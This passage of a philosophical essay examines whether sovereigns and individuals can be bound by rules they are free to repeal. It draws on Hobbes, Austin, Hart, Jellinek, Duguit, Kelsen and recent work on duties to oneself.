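Paul Schofield, in his book *Duty to Self* (2021), tries to keep the demand. Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, illustrates his idea with a smoker she calls Alan. Alan enjoys smoking now, but in twenty years he may be ill and have good reason to complain. Schofield thinks that Alan can owe it to himself to stop, because from his later perspective he could legitimately demand it. He can't waive the duty now, since only someone who occupies the later perspective could. Schofield thinks it is enough that the older Alan has different interests, and does not suppose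 that he is a different person.

The main objection is that people often reasonably accept harm now to avoid worse harm later. Yuliya Kanygina, in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021), imagines an operation that causes 100 units of pain now but prevents 600 units of chronic pain, 60 for each of ten later perspectives. If we compare the perspectives one at a time, as Schofield seems to require, the present one has the strongest complaint, and having the operation looks like an act of generosity that nobody could expect, though most people would call it sensible.

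Schofield replies that he has left open how much harm people may do to themselves. Janis David Schaab answers in *Binding Oneself* that duties to our later selves must then be much weaker than duties to other people, since we usually may not inflict an operation on one person to spare several others smaller pains. If the two relationships are as alike as Schofield says, he needs to explain why the duties differ in strength.

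Schofield also allows duties between roles a person has at the same time, such as parent and chess player. Baehni doubts that this helps with a monk who is entirely content with a life of devotion and has no second role from which to make demands. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, objects to dividing the self in this way because a person has interests beyond those of any single part.

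Even if these objections fail, the theory is hard to transfer to law. Alan's duty protects his later self from his earlier self, but a ruler who breaks her own decree is a later self acting against her earlier self. She may owe that earlier self something, but she does not need its permission, because the power to repeal belongs to whoever holds the office now, as Innocent III said of popes.

### Bound until released

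The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked Hobbes's premise in 1996. He imagined having the authority to make laws and making one that covered everybody, including himself. Muñoz quotes his conclusion that the law would bind him "as long as I do not repeal it". Cohen conceded that someone who can free himself at will cannot complain about being unfree. This does not help Hobbes much, because the people who complain when a ruler breaks the law are usually the ruler's subjects.

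Ordinary cases support Cohen. A student who can leave a course by signing a form still has to attend until she signs it. Singer, on the other side, offered little support for his third claim beyond saying that an obligation is essentially something you cannot release yourself from.

Tim Oakley (2017) rejected the third claim even for duties to other people. According to Kanygina, he argued that we have a moral right to direct our own lives, and that by deciding what to do we can change what we ought to do on balance. If Anna decides to spend the week at the seaside, her right to run her own life might outweigh a small promise to Ben about tomatoes. But outweighing a duty does not cancel it. Anna may be justified in going, but Ben could still reasonably expect an apology, which he could not if he had released her. Oakley's argument also seems to work only for minor duties, and a ruler can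 repeal a law without showing that it was minor.

Muñoz gives a more formal reply, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If a diamond stands for "it is permissible that", Hobbes's maxim becomes:

◊◊p → ◊p

In words, if it is permissible to make something permissible, it is permissible already. To show that this is not a truth of logic, Muñoz describes a state that bans birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exemption. He considers three situations:

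1. A man does not petition and does not bake.
2. He petitions and gets the exemption, but does not bake.
3. He gets the exemption and bakes.

The law in the first situation allows him to bring about the second, and the law in the second allows him to bring about the third. But the law in the first does not allow him to bake. So he may, without contradiction, make baking permissible before it is permissible.

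A defender of Hobbes could object that the original law forbids only baking without an exemption, so it already permits the third situation. That may describe the law better, but baking without an exemption would still be illegal, and our ruler does the equivalent by taxing without first repealing the ban.

### A duty that changes nothing?

Muñoz still thinks Hobbes was partly right. A sovereign who wants a free sandwich from a bakery can pass a law that sovereigns eat free. So the law against theft gives him no reason to go without the sandwich, only a reason not to take it before changing the law.

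Muñoz finds the same structure in some duties to other people. Suppose a man has promised to collect a friend from the airport and knows the friend will happily release him if asked. Muñoz says the man has a genuine duty to drive, but that the duty gives him no reason to drive, since he could just as well ring and ask to be released. This follows from a principle Muñoz calls Stability, that a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on one's not doing it.

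Schofield sees no reason to count a restraint as a duty if the person under it can release herself. He compares her to a detainee who has the keys to her own handcuffs.

Schaab agrees with Schofield that duties must give reasons, because otherwise it would make no sense to blame people for breaching them. In his example, Francis paints a masterpiece, destroys it because his brother mocked it, and later blames himself. His self-blame is hard to explain if destroying the painting also released him from a duty to preserve it, and that duty had never given him a reason to preserve it.

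But Schaab argues that a duty can give reasons even if it can be waived. The driver's duty disappears if he first rings his friend to ask for release, but not merely because he fails to drive. If he stays at home without ringing, he wrongs the friend waiting at the airport. Schaab is right, and Muñoz's own account leaves the driver with two acceptable choices, to drive or to ring. Similarly, a sovereign must either obey the law or repeal it. How much this restrains him depends on what he has to do to repeal it.

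### Telling release from violation

A person who has a duty to herself doesn't need to ask anyone else to release her from it. Kanygina thinks the paradox is really that a person who acts against such a duty seems to release herself from it by doing so, and so can never violate it.

Kanygina's solution is that a release must be autonomous, meaning roughly that the person endorses the choice on reflection. Bob, a medical student, injects himself with an experimental drug to impress his senior colleagues, knowing they would not really approve. Saloni, the project's leading scientist, injects herself with the same drug because she believes she is one test away from a breakthrough and has accepted the risk. Kanygina says Saloni released herself from a duty not to harm herself, whereas Bob violated his.

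One might object that people then violate duties to themselves only when they are confused or weak-willed, and so are never to blame. Kanygina replies that weakness of will is often no excuse, as with an adulterer. She also says that autonomy is necessary for release but may not be enough, since somebody who calmly decides to start taking heroin might still wrong herself. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt (2024) similarly hold in *Wronging Oneself* that we wrong ourselves when we do to ourselves what would wrong another person even with their consent.

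In a 2021 paper, Schaab argued that a person owes some duties to himself in a particular role, and that only motives belonging to that role can release him. If he owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper, his wish to play video games cannot release him, because he does not have that wish as a philosopher. Kanygina objects that people are seldom divided by role in this way. She adds that something must make the demand he makes as a philosopher legitimate, and that this may explain the duty without the demand.

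In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab defends his view with a series of cases. In the first, his future self can demand that he work on the paper, and he cannot get a release from that self. Schofield would say that this duty binds him. Next, the future self can travel back in time to release him, which is like meeting anyone else to whom one owes something. Then the future self can release him by telepathy. In the last case, the release comes from his present self as a philosopher. Schaab argues that none of these changes affects whether the duty binds, so if the first duty binds, the last one does too.

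Singer could reject the first case, since he denied all duties to oneself. Schofield could resist the last step, because in it a single person, with a single will, both gives and receives the release. The series is therefore more an argument against Schofield than a proof that duties to oneself exist.

Under both solutions, whether someone has released himself from a rule or violated it also depends on his state of mind, which other people cannot observe and he may misjudge. Bob could tell his colleagues that he had thought it over carefully, whether or not he had. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to hold somebody to a rule.

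Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, avoids some of these problems by considering duties to other people. He argues that a person can make a commitment to somebody else and still keep the power to release herself. For example, a baker might tell her customers that she will open on Sundays until further notice. She can give notice whenever she likes, but if she stays closed one Sunday without giving it, customers who walked across town have a fair complaint.

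A statute is more like the baker's announcement than like Alan's resolution to stop smoking. The ruler can repeal her tax rule by herself, but the merchants are the ones it protects. Hobbes would deny that she owes them anything, because of what he thought they had authorised. But he needs that further argument, because her power to repeal the rule doesn't show that she owes them nothing.

### What a repeal involves

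The ruler who forbade taxes without a vote of the estates can repeal her decree on her own. Suppose she wants money on 1 March, and that in her country a new decree takes effect thirty days after heralds have read it in the market towns and applies only to what people do from then on.

If she sends out the collectors that day without a repeal, everybody can tell that she has broken the rule. A merchant does not need to know her thoughts, because he can ask whether the heralds have announced a repeal. The collectors can ask too, and they have reason to, since he might sue them.

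If she repeals the rule instead, she has to wait thirty days. In that time, the war she wanted to pay for may end, her treasurer may find a lender, or she may calm down. The delay makes it harder for her to change the law in a fit of temper, much as Kanygina's condition prevents Bob from releasing himself in a moment of bravado. Outsiders can also check whether she has waited the full thirty days.

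Suppose she collects the tax on 1 March and announces the repeal a week later. From April she can tax alone, but the merchant can still claim back what she took in March. If the power to repeal were the same as a repeal, he would have no claim. Similarly, a traveller who could have got a free ticket by pressing a button, but didn't, is still travelling without a ticket.

By repealing the rule, she may also lose something she wanted to keep. If the rule applied to provincial governors as well, they can then tax without a vote too, and they may take money she had hoped to collect. She could avoid this by exempting only herself, as Muñoz's sovereign does with the sandwiches, but not in a country that requires laws to be general.

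So far, the argument has assumed that the ruler can repeal a rule alone. If repeal also requires an assembly's vote, the argument can apply only to the ruler and assembly together, and even they can repeal the rule only if enough members agree. The British government had this problem in 2019, when the House of Commons refused it the votes it needed for an early election.

### When the gap closes

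If the law of her country let her repeal a decree silently, just by deciding to, the merchant would no longer know whether he owed the tax. He might refuse to pay and then learn that she had already repealed the rule. A breach would still differ from a repeal, but only she could tell which had happened, as with Bob and his injection.

If the repeal also takes effect instantly, she never has to wait. She also loses nothing by freeing the governors, because she can repeal the rule at noon and enact it again five minutes later. She can then breach the rule only by forgetting about it. If she can also repeal retroactively, she can correct that breach once she remembers the rule.

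A sovereign can still, in rare cases, break a rule that she has the power to repeal. If she takes a merchant's silver without thinking of the rule against it and dies that night, she has broken a law she never repealed. The merchant has a claim against her estate, though it would be nearly impossible to prove. To remove even this case, the law would have to treat every act against the rule as a repeal of it. Muñoz calls rights of this kind "finkish", meaning that choosing to do what they forbid is enough to waive them.

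A defender of Hobbes can reply that this last case hardly matters. If a ruler can remove a bond whenever she likes, it makes no difference to how she behaves, so whether we call her bound is only a question of wording. That is nearly right for a ruler with all these powers. Anyone predicting whether she would tax the merchants could ignore the decree and ask only whether she wanted the money. The decree would not guide her officials either, because they could never be sure it was still in force.

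But the reply depends on repeal taking no time or effort, and the power to repeal a rule doesn't guarantee that. When the ruler had to send out heralds and wait thirty days, she had as much power to repeal the rule as she has now, yet the rule still affected what she could do on 1 March. The defender may say that the procedure restrained her then, not the rule about taxes. But without that rule, she would have had nothing to repeal and could have sent the collectors at once.

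At least for practical purposes, a sovereign's power to repeal a rule means that it does not bind her only if she can repeal it alone, silently, immediately and retroactively. If she needs other people's votes, she may not get them. If she has to announce the repeal or wait for it to take effect, she breaks the rule by acting before then. If she can repeal the rule only for the future, what she did before the repeal remains unlawful.

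Hobbes's sovereign does not meet all of these conditions, because he has to make his laws known, including those that repeal others. The man who promised himself he would give up smoking comes much closer to meeting them. He can let himself off without telling anyone, and can decide the next morning that last night's cigarette did not count.

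## Why did Austin deny that a sovereign can have legal limits?

Austin held that a sovereign's own laws do not bind it, even while they remain in force, because no human superior commands it to obey them. Like Hobbes, he also thought that a sovereign could repeal any of its laws whenever it liked, but his main argument does not depend on this power or on how long a repeal takes.

Austin denied that a sovereign can have legal limits in the sixth and last lecture of *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), a book based on his lectures at the University of London. He wanted to separate positive law from the things people confuse with it, such as divine law, morality and the "laws" of physics. His denial follows from the definitions he uses to make this separation.

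### Commands and habits

Austin defines a command as a wish expressed by somebody who is able and willing to harm the other person for ignoring it. A courteous petition from armed soldiers can therefore be a command, and the sternest wording doesn't make an order a command if the speaker cannot hurt anyone. Whoever receives a command has a duty, meaning that he is liable to the harm, which Austin calls a sanction. Offering a reward doesn't turn a wish into a command, but the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to do so.

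A law is a general command. A sovereign's standing ban on exporting grain would be a law, but an order to stop the grain now loaded for export would be only a particular command.

Under these definitions, a person has a duty only if he is liable to a sanction. A ruler whom no human superior can punish therefore has no legal duties, whatever he may have signed. The definitions already contain much of the later proof.

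Austin defines a sovereign as a person or body that is habitually obeyed and does not habitually obey anyone else. The French government remained sovereign in 1815 because it obeyed the allied armies occupying France only rarely and briefly. A viceroy isn't sovereign, even if everybody in his province habitually obeys him, because he habitually obeys the government that sent him.

Deference to public opinion does not count as obedience, since the public is not a definite body that can give orders. The Turkish sultan remained sovereign as long as he only worried about what the Janissaries, his standing troops, might think. If they had regularly given him orders as an organised body, and he had regularly obeyed, they would have shared his sovereignty or taken all of it.

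### The proof

Austin's proof goes roughly like this:

1. A legal duty comes from a command that a sovereign gives to somebody subject to it.
2. So a sovereign with a legal duty would be subject to a higher sovereign.
3. Nobody who is subject to a higher sovereign is sovereign.
4. So a sovereign with a legal duty would be both sovereign and not sovereign.

He concludes that supreme power limited by positive law is "a flat contradiction in terms".

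Suppose, though, that a king has to obey a court about his debts and nobody about anything else. He might go years without an order from the court, so he is hardly in a habit of obedience, and Austin allows a sovereign to obey other people's commands occasionally. The first premise still rules out the king's legal duty, because under it only people who are already subject to a sovereign can have legal duties. Austin's definitions therefore make a legally bound sovereign a contradiction.

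Hart (1961) makes a similar point in *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Austin defines the sovereign as legally unlimited, and we can't infer anything about an actual state from that definition. The theory is important because Austin also claims that every society with law has such a sovereign, which could turn out to be false.

Austin adds Hobbes's regress argument, with sovereigns in place of judges, and concludes that legal limits would only move the absolute power somewhere else.

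Austin gives a separate argument about laws that a sovereign makes for itself. The sovereign can repeal such a law, and if it doesn't, no legal sanction forces it to obey. A man may resolve to fine himself for every cigarette he smokes, but whether he pays depends on his own will, so in Austin's view he has not set himself a law. A sovereign's resolution may bind its successors a little more, because the public may expect them to keep it, but even then it is only a rule of positive morality.

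### Unconstitutional but not illegal

The Roman people resolved never to pass a law that punished a particular person, and put the resolution into the Twelve Tables, their earliest code. Austin considered the resolution an ethical maxim that looked like a law. If the people later passed a law punishing a particular person, the Roman courts could not treat it as invalid. The union of England and Scotland included a declaration that Parliament must preserve both countries' established churches, which Austin likewise considered only advice to later Parliaments.

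Austin therefore distinguishes unconstitutional acts from illegal ones. A sovereign acts unconstitutionally in the looser sense if it breaks a principle that it has habitually followed and that the public approves of. It does so in the stricter sense if it breaks constitutional law, by which Austin means the rules about who holds the sovereignty and how they share it. But these rules are only positive morality when applied to the sovereign, so it cannot act illegally by breaking them.

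Austin applies the distinction to the Salic law. He says that if a king of France had decreed that his only daughter should succeed him, the decree would have been unconstitutional but legal, and his subjects could not legally have resisted it. Most French lawyers would have called such a decree void, and Austin's own remark that the courts cherished the old rule supports them. The decree would also have taken effect only after the king's death, when he could no longer make the judges uphold it.

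Austin held that constitutional law can be law in the full sense for individual members of a sovereign body, since the body can bind each of them. He saw the English maxim that the king can do no wrong as only an exemption that Parliament could end. An absolute monarch, however, has no colleagues with whom he could make a law that binds him.

Subjects sometimes sue the sovereign and win. Austin says that they have only something like a legal right, because the sovereign can defeat the claim by abolishing the law, either entirely or just for that case. He also says that the sovereign has no legal rights against its subjects. A legal right needs one party to hold it, another to owe the duty and a sovereign to confer it, and nobody can confer a right on himself. British politicians had insisted on their right to tax the American colonists. Austin thought this was nonsense if they meant a legal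 right, although no law prevented them from collecting the tax.

On this view, the ruler who decreed that nobody may levy a tax without a vote of the estates has only announced a principle. If she taxes alone, the tax is legal. The merchant may appeal to her conscience or to public opinion. He may even sue, if she lets him, but he has no legal right to keep his silver from her, nor does she have a legal right to take it.

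### Who is sovereign in Britain and America?

Austin's theory requires every independent state with a legal system to have a sovereign, so he had to say who it was in Britain. For most of the lecture, he treats the king, Lords and Commons in Parliament as the sovereign. But he also says that, strictly speaking, members of the House of Commons are only trustees for the people who elect them, so the sovereign consists of the king, the peers and the voters.

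Austin seems to have hesitated over how completely voters hand over their power. He first says that they do so completely enough that the Commons could join the king and peers in extending its own term from seven years to twenty. Soon afterwards, he calls it absurd to suppose that voters authorise their representatives to defeat the purposes for which they elected them. He reconciles the two statements by saying that representatives hold their power on trust, but that only moral sanctions enforce the trust.

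If Parliament did extend its term to twenty years, the courts would apply the statute and would not hear the voters' objections, so the voters would have no legal way to stop it. Parliament would have no legal limits, even though it would be subordinate to a sovereign that includes the voters. It is hard to see how most of the country could be in a habit of obeying the voters.

The Reform Act makes the difficulty worse. Parliament passed it in 1832, the year Austin published his book, and it gave the vote to many more men. If the voters were part of the sovereign, then the sovereign's trustees had changed who belonged to it.

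The United States posed a different problem because, as Austin accepted, its courts enforced legal limits on legislatures. The voters of New York had made the state's constitution themselves, and the courts there treated conflicting statutes as invalid, just as an English court would treat a town's unauthorised bylaw. Austin concluded that the voters were a second, superior legislature. For the whole country, he placed sovereignty in the citizens who elect the state legislatures, taken together as one body. His evidence was Article V of the Constitution, which lets three-quarters of the states ratify amendments.

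Hart doubts that the electorate gives anybody orders. Voters who leave a constitution unamended may not know what is in it, or may not care. Their inaction is therefore weaker evidence of a command than the silence of a general who watches a sergeant give an order.

He also points out that amendments could not remove some restrictions. Until 1808 no amendment could affect two clauses of the Constitution, one of which protected the import of slaves, and no state may ever lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Austin's footnote on Article V quotes the amendment procedure but omits these exceptions.

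A defender of Austin can explain the rule protecting each state's equal vote in the Senate by saying that the sovereign, at least on that question, includes the state that would lose its vote. This does not explain the slave trade clause, because before 1808 an amendment to that clause was void even if every state supported it. Under the Constitution, the United States therefore had either no sovereign or a legally limited one until 1808. The defender's only remaining reply is that the states could have first amended Article V to remove the exception, and then changed the protected clause. The text does not expressly forbid this, but allowing it would have made the exception pointless.

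### What people will not obey

Jeremy Bentham, the greatest influence on Austin's legal theory, also based sovereignty on obedience. But in *A Fragment on Government* (1776) he said that a supreme government's authority was indefinite except where an express convention limited it, as when one state had submitted to another on agreed terms. He thought that anyone who called such limits impossible would have to say that the German Empire, the Dutch provinces and the Swiss cantons had no government.

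Bentham thought limits were possible because people can be willing to obey a ruler in some matters and not in others. In *Of Laws in General*, which he wrote around 1782 and left unpublished, he remarks that the Jews would have done anything else for King Antiochus but would not eat his pork. If most people habitually obey a king except about religion, their habit makes him sovereign except about religion. An express convention is useful because everybody then knows in advance what the exception is. Without one, a king and his subjects may each believe that the other has gone too far.

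Austin complained that Bentham's definition of political society failed to say that the ruler must not habitually obey anyone else. The criticism is fair but does not affect the point about partial obedience. Austin's own definition also allows for partial obedience, since it requires most people to obey the sovereign habitually, but not in everything.

Bentham also thought that rulers could address laws to themselves. He admitted that no court could punish a sovereign for breaking one, but thought religion and public opinion could still give the sovereign a reason to comply. Austin agreed that sovereigns fear God and their subjects, but he called the resulting rules divine law and positive morality, so here the two men differ mainly over how to use the word "law". They disagree more seriously about conventions that exclude a matter from the king's power. Bentham thought the king had no authority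 over that matter, while Austin thought he kept full legal authority over it, even if using it would anger his subjects.

### Rex and his son

Hart tests the idea of habitual obedience on an imaginary king, Rex. His people have obeyed him for years without any view on whether he is entitled to obedience. When Rex dies, his son, Rex II, issues his first order. Nobody is yet in the habit of obeying the son, so by Austin's definition he isn't sovereign and the order isn't law. In a real monarchy, the order would usually be law at once, and would remain law even if Rex II died the same evening.

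Old laws raise a similar problem. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes in violation of the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although George II, who was king when the Act passed, was no longer habitually obeyed. Austin had borrowed Hobbes's answer that the lawmaker is the person whose authority keeps a law in force. On this account, the Parliament of 1944 had tacitly commanded the Act by letting the courts enforce it. Hart replies that judges apply some Victorian statutes and disregard others that Parliament repealed under Edward VII. They decide which to apply by checking what past Parliaments enacted and repealed, and need no evidence of the present Parliament's unstated wishes.

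Hart's own explanation is that people accept rules about who may make law. He distinguishes rules from habits. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday, nobody criticises a neighbour for staying at home, but if they have a rule that men take their hats off in church, they criticise a man who keeps his on and think his breach justifies the criticism. A rule that the king's eldest son succeeds him can give Rex II the right to legislate before anybody has obeyed him. In a large modern state, most citizens know little about such rules, and Hart thinks it is mainly officials who have to accept them.

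Austin had partly anticipated this objection. According to Hart's notes, he allowed that people might habitually obey whoever met a general description, such as the eldest male descendant of some ancestor, much as drivers stop for anyone in a police uniform. This seems to be a good answer to part of Hart's objection, because it gives a reason to expect that Rex II's subjects will obey him. But it doesn't explain his right to be obeyed. If everybody obeys a usurper, the old habit has ended, but people who accept the old rule of succession can say that he has no right to the throne.

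### Limits that nobody commands

A rule that makes Rex the lawmaker can also limit his powers. Suppose the courts accept his word as law except when he orders imprisonment without trial. If he gives such an order anyway, he disobeys nobody and breaches no duty. The order is void, and a judge who follows the rule will release the prisoner.

Hart therefore says that legal limits on a legislature are disabilities, not duties. Austin's proof shows at most that a sovereign has no legal duties, so it does not rule out disabilities. A disability also does not require anyone above Rex. Conversely, Rex's decrees could still be the highest law in his own country even if he habitually obeyed the king of a neighbouring one, as long as no rule in Rex's country gave that king authority.

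Austin knew that a legal act could be invalid without anybody being punished for it. His examples were a royal proclamation that claimed the force of a statute and unconstitutional statutes passed by the New York legislature. These did not worry him, because neither the king alone nor the legislature was sovereign. Yet a court can decide whether a document is a valid law without knowing whether its author has a superior.

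Hart has a further argument against making the voters sovereign. In a democracy where nearly every adult can vote, most of the society would be in the habit of obeying itself. A defender can reply that people give orders in their official capacity, as voters, and obey them in their private capacity. Hart accepts the distinction but says it depends on rules about who may vote and what counts as an election. Those rules cannot all be the voters' own commands, because until some such rules exist, nobody can tell the electorate's commands from the acts of a crowd.

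### What an Austinian can still say

The most direct reply is to reinterpret disabilities as commands. The rule about imprisonment without trial could be an order to judges and jailers not to hold anyone a court has not tried. If Rex gave the order, he can withdraw it. If somebody else gave it and Rex must accept it, that person seems to be the sovereign, or at least part of it. But perhaps nobody gave the order, and the judges follow the rule and expect one another to do so. Austin would then class the rule as positive morality.

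Austin is free to use the words in this way, but doing so conflicts with his aim of distinguishing the rules that courts enforce from the rules that only opinion upholds. If a court releases a prisoner because the king's order was void, a lawyer advising the prisoner's family has to treat the rule that made it void as law, but Austin would have to put that rule in the same class as the rules of fashion.

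An Austinian can also point out that such limits last only as long as officials uphold them, as the end of absolute rule in Denmark suggests. Hart would agree, since he says that a society can stop accepting its basic rules, gradually or in a revolution. But this shows only that legal limits can be fragile, not that they are impossible.

Hart proves only that a supreme lawmaker can have legal limits. He accepts that a society might give Rex power to legislate on every subject. The British Parliament was usually thought to have this power, a view that A. V. Dicey later made famous. So Austin may have been right that some sovereigns have no legal limits, but he was wrong to think that this followed from the nature of law.

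Hart's point about disabilities also leaves open whether a sovereign can have a duty to obey its own laws. He says briefly that once we think of laws as standards rather than orders, there is no reason why Rex's own legislation should not bind him. In the previous chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he compares legislating to making a promise, in which a person uses a power given by rules to put himself under an obligation. The comparison is imperfect because someone who makes a promise usually needs another person to release him, and Rex does not.

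Even if a monarch can release himself from his own laws, he must legislate to do so, and most of what he does is not legislation. If he bans hunting in the spring, for example, going hunting in April does not repeal the ban. He acts as a lawmaker when he signs the law and as a private person when he hunts, so the law can apply to him as it does to anyone else. Austin accepted this for members of Parliament, who must obey the statutes they vote for, but denied it for an absolute monarch because he thought a duty had to be imposed by someone else.

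Hart could take his own point about powers further. He supposes that Rex must use a special style for his official orders so that people can tell them from his private wishes. He says this need not count as a limit, because Rex can still legislate on any subject. But an order in the wrong style is void for the same reason as an order on a forbidden subject, because Rex has no power to make law that way. The rule about style is a disability too, though a mild one. It also prevents him from repealing the hunting law just by hunting.

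The most difficult question for Hart is whether a sovereign can change the rules that make it sovereign. He is right that those rules cannot all have started as its commands, since people must be able to recognise the sovereign's commands before it can give any. Hans Kelsen dealt with the same problem by saying that lawyers presuppose a basic norm. Parliament did not invent the rule that made it the lawmaker, but it still changed who could vote in its elections in 1832. The judges accepted the change. If they had refused, Parliament could hardly have settled the matter with another statute, because they would have doubted that one for the same reason.

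## Can a state limit itself by its own law?

Austin defined the sovereign as the person or body whom everybody else obeyed, and Hart replied that rules decide who that is. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Gerber and Paul Laband, the leading public lawyers of the later nineteenth century, treated the state itself as sovereign. They saw it as a legal person, much like a company, with a will that it expressed in statutes. Kings, ministers and parliaments were only its organs. This theory suited the German Empire of 1871, where it was hard to say whether the emperor, the parliament or the governments of the twenty-five states were sovereign.

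It was hard to explain citizens' rights under this theory. If a baker has a right against the state, some law must require the state to respect that right. But according to these lawyers the state was the source of all law, so it had made that law and could repeal it. Dyzenhaus (2015), in *Kelsen, Heller and Schmitt*, calls this the paradox of sovereignty.

In 1749, Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered the ordinary courts closed to subjects whose private interests clashed with public ones. Later in the century, German lawyers got around such rules through the legal fiction that the treasury was a separate person, which a subject could sue for compensation even though he could not sue the state itself.

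A more promising answer was to divide the state's will. Lorenz von Stein, a professor in Vienna, saw that an undivided will could hardly carry out a judgment against itself. He therefore distinguished the legislature, which was supreme, from the administration, which courts could hold to the legislature's statutes.

Prussia's new administrative courts soon did this. In 1879 the Berlin police limited the height of buildings near the war memorial on the Kreuzberg, a hill in the city, to protect the view. They refused a landowner a building permit, and he sued. In 1882 the Supreme Administrative Court held that the order was void, because the Prussian code of 1794 let the police prevent dangers but gave them no power to protect views. The state's law had limited its police, but the legislature could change that law, and as Dyzenhaus explains, the dominant school did not allow judges to review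 whether statutes were constitutional.

### Jhering's gardener

Rudolf von Jhering, a professor at Göttingen, tried to explain in 1877 why a state with nobody above it would obey its own rules. He admitted that whoever lays down a norm can withdraw it, and that no law is unalterable. But he saw this as separate from how the author treats the norm while it lasts. A despot means his norms to bind only his subjects, and ignores them when they become inconvenient. Jhering called such norms unilaterally binding. A norm is bilaterally binding if its issuer also means to respect it, and he thought only a state with norms of this kind has law in the full sense.

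Jhering also held that every legal norm is ultimately addressed to officials. Under Roman law, for example, a son under his father's authority was not liable for a loan. A state that issues such a rule is telling judges what to do when the lender sues, so it is already giving instructions to part of itself.

Jhering thought the state follows its own rules out of self-interest. A gardener looks after a tree for its fruit, and a government that looks after its law gets prosperous subjects and obedience to its orders. Jhering cited the edict of 429, in which a Roman emperor professed himself bound by the laws, as a notable admission by an absolute ruler. He thought governments took centuries, with many relapses, to learn that following their own law benefits them.

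In the meantime, he relied on independent courts and the people's own sense of right as safeguards. This sense begins with private law, because even a selfish man notices when somebody takes his field. He later learns that his own rights are unsafe if the government can ignore his neighbour's. The sense of right never develops under a despot, whose subjects are safe only as long as they escape his notice.

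This explains well why a sensible government obeys its laws, but it does not show that the government has to. If obeying a law does the government more harm than good, it may abandon the law. Jhering accepted this for the legislature, which he placed above the law. He reasoned that because the legislature always has the right to change the law, nothing it enacts can be legally arbitrary, and its duty to legislate for the good of society is only moral.

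### Jellinek's self-limitation

Georg Jellinek wanted a legal obligation as well as a motive. In his 1880 book on the legal nature of treaties, he argued that a treaty can legally bind a sovereign state because the state obliges itself. He adapted the idea from Kant, who had said that a moral person is subject only to laws that he gives himself.

In his preface, Jellinek warned lawyers who denied that international law was law that their denial also cast doubt on constitutional law. If a sovereign state cannot bind itself to France by a treaty, it is hard to see how it can bind itself to its own citizens by a constitution. Anyone who regards the constitution as binding law has therefore already accepted that a state can limit itself. This argument works well against a lawyer who thinks the constitution is binding law but treaties are not, but someone like Austin would have denied that either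 was.

Lagi (2016) describes Jellinek as a liberal who wanted constitutions and guarantees of public law to prevent despotism. Jellinek's *System of Subjective Public Rights* (1892) sets out what the state's self-limitation gives the citizen. A citizen owes the state obedience, but he also has an area of freedom that officials may not enter, claims to state services such as the protection of the courts, and a share in forming the state's will, for instance by voting. A landowner in Berlin who sues the police is therefore using a right the state has given him rather than asking for a favour.

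Jellinek defended the general doctrine in his *General Theory of the State* (1900). His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A state can act only through human beings, such as ministers and judges.
2. Only a legal order can make what these people want count as the will of the state.
3. So the state may choose which legal order to have, but cannot choose to have none and still be a state.
4. When it makes a law, it instructs its officials to apply it and assures its subjects that they will.
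5. What officials do is what the state does, so a law that binds all the officials binds the state.

The third step is the strongest. A king can abolish his parliament, but he cannot abolish every rule about whose orders count, because then his own orders would not count. The fifth step is weaker, because a law can bind officials in their daily work and still leave the legislature free to change it. Jellinek could reply that members of the legislature are also organs of the state and must follow the procedure for legislating.

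### A limit that one can remove

According to the Encyclopaedia of State and Law's *Leon Duguit*, the French jurist Léon Duguit wrote the first major statement of his own theory as a response to Jellinek's book on public rights. He objected that a limit somebody can create, change or remove as he pleases does not limit him. Hobbes made the same argument about repeal, but Duguit used it to argue for a law that the state could not remove.

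The objection is still current. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, quotes the French legal theorist Michel Troper's remark that "self-limitations are not real limitation". Benvenisti observes that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, could expect his release later, just as a people can withdraw its consent to be bound. But Ulysses could not untie himself while the Sirens were singing. He needed his sailors to do it, and they had wax in their ears and orders to ignore him. A state's officials can similarly hold it to its own law if they keep applying that law when a minister wants them to ignore it.

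Jellinek can reply that the state can remove any particular limit, but must use law to do so and is then bound by the law it has made instead. The Kreuzberg case gives this reply some support. In 1907 Prussia passed a statute requiring the authorities to refuse permission for buildings that would grossly disfigure a street or square. The state did get wider powers over how buildings looked, but this took twenty-five years and the consent of both houses of parliament.

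The reply is less reassuring to a citizen who fears the legislature. Even if the state must always have some law, the next one could take away his house. A rule that every order of the chancellor is valid law would also be a legal order, and it would satisfy Jellinek's third step. The chancellor would then be much like the ruler who can repeal her laws silently and immediately. Jellinek shows that a state must have law, but how well that law protects citizens depends on its content and on how hard it is to change.

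Duguit's own solution was to deny that the state is a person. He considered its sovereignty a relic of the time when kingdoms belonged to princes. He said that in reality there are only people strong enough to govern others, and that they are subject to a law that arises from people's dependence on one another. According to the encyclopedia entry *Duguit, Léon*, he regarded rulers' acts as unlawful and therefore invalid if they used their power arbitrarily, against the interests of society.

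If social interdependence limits the state, the state cannot remove that limit by legislation, because no law can change the fact that bakers need millers. But people disagree about what interdependence requires. A factory owner and his workers could both appeal to it in a dispute about working hours, and a court that followed Duguit would have to choose between them without a text to guide it. According to the same entry, Duguit's project is larger than his talk of "limiting the State" suggests, because he has to determine what every law should contain.

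### Kelsen removes the person

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had studied with Jellinek at Heidelberg, agreed that the trouble came from treating the state as a person. He replaced it with a system of norms. Suppose that a man in uniform takes ten silver coins from a merchant. Kelsen's argument can be put in five steps:

1. Nobody sees a state take the coins. People see a man take them.
2. The man may be a tax collector or a robber in costume, and his movements look the same in either case.
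3. He is a tax collector, and his act is an act of the state, only if a legal norm authorises it.
4. The acts of thousands of collectors, judges and soldiers are all acts of one state because the norms that authorise them belong to one legal order.
5. "The state" is therefore a name for that legal order, pictured as a person. No separate being stands above the law and needs to be bound by it.

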